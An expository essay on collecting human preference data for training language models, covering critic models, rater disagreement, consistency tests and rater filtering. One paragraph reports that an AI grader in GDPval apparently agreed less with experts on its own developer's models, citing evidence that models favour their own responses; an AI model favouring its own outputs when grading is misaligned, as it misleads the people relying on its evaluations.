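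McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with these models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Even a fairly accurate critic can produce many false alarms when most responses are sound. Suppose 20 out of 100 responses contain a factual error. The critic flags 16 of these 20, but also 16 of the 80 sound responses, so half of its flags are wrong. A rater who trusts every flag will reject 16 sound responses. If she instead spends two minutes checking each flag, she can find 16 of the 20 errors in about an hour, while checking all 100 responses at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. But she will miss the other four errors unless she also checks some unflagged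 responses.

A model can also make the whole judgement. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with the experts less about work from OpenAI's more capable models. The grader was an OpenAI model, and they cite evidence that models often favour their own responses. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would also repeat their mistakes, including any tendency to favour good formatting.

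For code and mathematics, programs now do some of the checking that people once did. Software tests catch bugs that a rater would otherwise have to find by reading, but they miss any bug that appears only with an input nobody thought to test. A proof checker such as Lean goes further and verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A mathematician then has to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem to make sure they match what she meant, and these are usually much shorter than the proof.

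## Questions of taste and value

Checking can't settle whether an answer about choosing a necklace as a gift should be 50 words or 350. Two raters can read both versions carefully, agree that one is far more thorough, and still choose differently because one of them wanted a quick answer. Their recorded choices look the same as those of two raters who couldn't tell the versions apart.

### Which is sweeter, and which do you like?

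Sensory scientists distinguish analytic questions, such as "Which drink is sweeter?", from hedonic ones, such as "Which drink do you like?" An analytic question is about the drink, and a taster can get it wrong, while a hedonic question is about the taster's own enjoyment. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls it the field's "central dogma" that the method must suit the purpose of the test, and the choice of people follows from that. Trained tasters answer analytic questions and need not buy the product regularly, while regular users answer hedonic questions and are not tested on how well they can taste differences.

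In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela give two reasons for not asking a trained panel what it likes. Trained tasters learn to set aside their preferences and apply fixed criteria, so they no longer respond to the product as a customer would. A panel of about ten people is also too small to represent a market.

The opposite rule, that ordinary consumers can't answer analytic questions, is no longer held as firmly. In one study of vanilla desserts cited by Ares and Varela, most individual consumers could not rate the differences in texture on a scale, but the consumers' average scores showed the same differences as a trained panel's.

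"Which response is better?" mixes the two kinds of question. If a developer trains raters to apply its criteria and then treats their choices as evidence of what users like, it makes the mistake the dogma is meant to prevent. The developer could instead ask trained raters which response is more detailed or more formal, and ask users which they would rather receive.

### Qualities with an ideal point

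For some qualities, more is always better. Nobody minds an answer being more accurate. Other qualities have an ideal point, which differs from person to person. Sugar improves lemonade until it becomes too sweet, and detail, formality and humour work the same way in text. A simple model is

dissatisfaction = (actual amount - ideal amount)²

Suppose 100 raters compare a 50-word answer with a 350-word one. Half of them want 50 words and half want 350, and each picks the answer she wants 90% of the time. The short answer gets

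0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

of the votes, which is what it would get if everyone tossed a coin. A reward model trained on these votes will give both answers the same score, as if length didn't matter, although it matters to every rater.

If a 200-word answer is added, and choices depend on the difference in dissatisfaction, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who want 50 words choose the 200-word answer over the short one 37% of the time, and those who want 350 words do so 84% of the time. The 200-word answer therefore gets about 60% of the votes against either the short or the long answer. Training would push the model towards 200 words, which is nobody's ideal. That may be a sensible compromise if everyone has to get the same answer, but a chatbot can easily let users choose the length.

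### Asking the same raters again

To tell disagreement from guessing, the developer can show raters the same pair again some weeks later. A rater who guesses will make the same choice half the time, while one who picks her preferred length 90% of the time will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

| | Everyone guesses | Two groups with opposite ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the short answer | 50% | 50% |
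| Two different raters agree | 50% | 50% |
| One rater agrees with herself | 50% | 82% |

The gap between the last two rows measures how much raters really differ. If p is a rater's own probability of choosing the short answer, then

agreement with herself - agreement with others = 2 × variance of p between raters

In the example, p is 0.9 for half the raters and 0.1 for the rest, so the variance is 0.16 and the gap is 32 points. The developer should reverse the order of the responses when showing them a second time, as in a test for fatigue.

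*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test in which people rated how similar two responses were in meaning and in form. When they saw the pairs again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating 19 times out of 24 for meaning and 18 times out of 24 for form. Different people agreed less about meaning than about form. This suggests that they had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although 24 repeats are very few.

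*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a similar pattern for preferences when people judged answers to their own questions. With ordinary instructions to the model, 38.7% of choices favoured answers that used stored facts about the person, 41.9% favoured answers that didn't, and the rest were ties. People agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, more than guessing would produce, so the near-even split doesn't show that they were indifferent. They preferred the personalised answers by 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both, but the plain ones by 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each person judged different questions, so it is unclear how much of the overall split came from differences in taste.

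### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as divided if raters favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24%. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

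The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
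| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. There is evidence that raters favour long answers on average, but the figures for length suggest that many individual raters don't.

However, the researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. When one answer about necklaces has 356 words and the other has 53, length is the obvious explanation, even if a rater chose based on tone or hardly read either answer. The analysis also didn't include repeated judgements, so it can't show how many raters would have made the same choice again.

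Reward models can hide these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores from 1 to 5, and it scored sharply divided pairs much like pairs with a clear winner. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. They also trained models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at identifying divided pairs, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

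More recent work has collected more opinions per response. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, for which several answers may be equally good. Collecting varied opinions isn't enough if the developer then trains the model towards a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) finds this problem even in methods meant to respect diversity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing every rater's labels instead of only the combined result, but concedes that telling real differences from mistakes "remains a practical challenge".

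### Opinions made up on the spot

While Zhang and colleagues treat most disagreement as a sign of real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many of the answers are preferences at all. They distinguish four types of answer. Their examples come from people who scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Type of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
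|---|---|---|
| No real view | Scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| A view made up on the spot | Scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| A fault of the measuring instrument | Scored a reply that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
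| A genuine preference, perhaps not yet settled | Scored a reply that agreed with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it |

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later, which suggested that they had no opinion to report. Psychologists have also found that people often build a preference out of whatever comes to mind when someone asks. A person who thinks first of fairness may like a neutral answer about Kanye West, but find it evasive on another day.

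Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing a rater's answers to different items about the same value. Different answers to a repeated item suggest that the rater has no real view, and different answers to a reworded one suggest that she made up her view on the spot. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, none of the tests would reliably detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while others take it to mean "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

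Ghafouri and colleagues ran the first test on data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choice and scored the replies. In 44 cases, the same person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these cases (57%) to the person having no real view, 14 (32%) to a view made up on the spot, 4 to faults of the instrument and 1 to a genuine view.

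These percentages describe the 44 inconsistent cases, not ratings in general. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They could not imagine one for greetings and thanks, so it is unsurprising that all 18 of these cases were classified as "no real view".

The "Hello" scores may also be less absurd than they look. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants scored up to four opening replies together, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with no visible numbers. The same person might give a plain greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 10 beside three charming ones, and both scores would reflect a real preference among the replies shown.

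Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% (136 of 683 pairs) in the same table. The 56% probably comes from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which seems to include different replies to the same prompt. People should score those differently if one reply is better.

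Political scientists have disputed Converse's conclusion for decades. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, describe the objection that people with stable attitudes can still give answers that change if the questions measure those attitudes badly. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that this is what happens, and that averaging many questions about one issue removes much of the error. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* also reports surprisingly stable preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

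The same argument applies to raters. Suppose a rater mildly prefers short answers and picks them 65% of the time. If she sees the same pair twice, she will make the same choice only 54.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But over 100 different pairs she will pick about 65 short answers, and a guesser would pick that many less than once in 500 tries. A developer can therefore measure her preference from many labels, even though each label is unreliable.

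### Where the 18.6% and the 13 points come from

In Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Neither figure measures quite what the summary suggests, and both come from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), not from PRISM. For that dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

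The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If a developer removed the less consistent half, the overall mean would move by about half as much, 6.6 points.

To label each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from each group and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. The 11% change from filtering out inconsistent raters is still substantial, but Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily.

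The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. A rater who gives every prompt about child safety 95 and every prompt about money 15 would count as very consistent. If another rater judges each request by how dangerous it is, and her scores on both themes run from 10 to 90, she would count as inconsistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to vary in harmfulness, so careful raters should have given them different scores.

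A separate test of rewording is more relevant to the argument. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 0 is hard to defend, but raters as a group also scored the first request 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

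### Whom a consistency filter removes

Raters who counted as more consistent also gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of 0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgements make the combined ratings too lenient. But a developer who keeps only consistent raters will also mostly keep strict ones. This would change whose values the model learns, even if every rater had a genuine view.

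Filtering out inconsistent raters probably wouldn't disproportionately exclude any demographic group, because age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. The filter can still remove a viewpoint shared by people from many groups.

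In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common rater filters on two datasets that identified the spammers, people who answer carelessly to earn money quickly. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the honest raters, and the filter in Ghafouri and colleagues' test removed half.

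Most of the spammers were hard to distinguish from honest raters, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. A rater who always clicks "not harmful" will pass any consistency test, so developers also need questions with known answers.

Real repeats can also help separate hard cases from poor raters. If most raters change their minds about an item, it is probably difficult or ambiguous. If one rater changes her mind about items on which everyone else is steady, she is probably a poor rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which would raise the cost by roughly the same percentage. With 20 repeats, a rater who guesses would match her earlier choice about 10 times, and one who prefers the same response 90% of the time would match it about 16 times. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering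 or weighting raters in this way produces a better reward model.

### Writing what you want and judging for others

A rater who wants a short answer can write one, and its length shows roughly how long she thinks an answer should be. If she instead chooses a 50-word answer over a 350-word one, that shows only that her ideal is probably below 200 words. If her ideal could be anywhere from 0 to 400 words, it would take three comparisons without mistakes to narrow it to a 50-word range. But writing an answer might take her ten minutes, and it may be short because she got tired or ran out of things to say.

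When a rater can name the quality she wants, writing "about 100 words, please" is quicker than judging responses or writing one herself. PRISM's participants similarly wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted AI to behave before they talked to the models. This doesn't work for qualities that people recognise only when they see them. Few people could describe in advance a new joke that they would find funny, but people can easily choose the funnier of two jokes.

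Judging for a stranger is harder because the rater has to guess what the stranger wants. Facts about the person may not help much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to users' stored memories predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, little better than always picking the more popular kind of answer. Human raters might do better, but they usually know nothing about the user except the question.

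A writer also has to guess what the stranger would like, but she needs only one answer that would satisfy them. A rater who sees two such answers must still say which is better. In that case, writing may require less knowledge of the stranger's taste than judging does, even if it takes longer.

Questions of value differ from questions of taste because other people may bear the consequences. A developer can let each user choose how long answers should be, but not whether the model should explain how to disable a reactor's alarms. Someone has to set a policy. Zhang and colleagues mention one option, which is to refuse whenever any group of users thinks the model should. Raters can then answer the analytic question of whether a response follows the policy, and leave the choice of policy to whoever is responsible for it.
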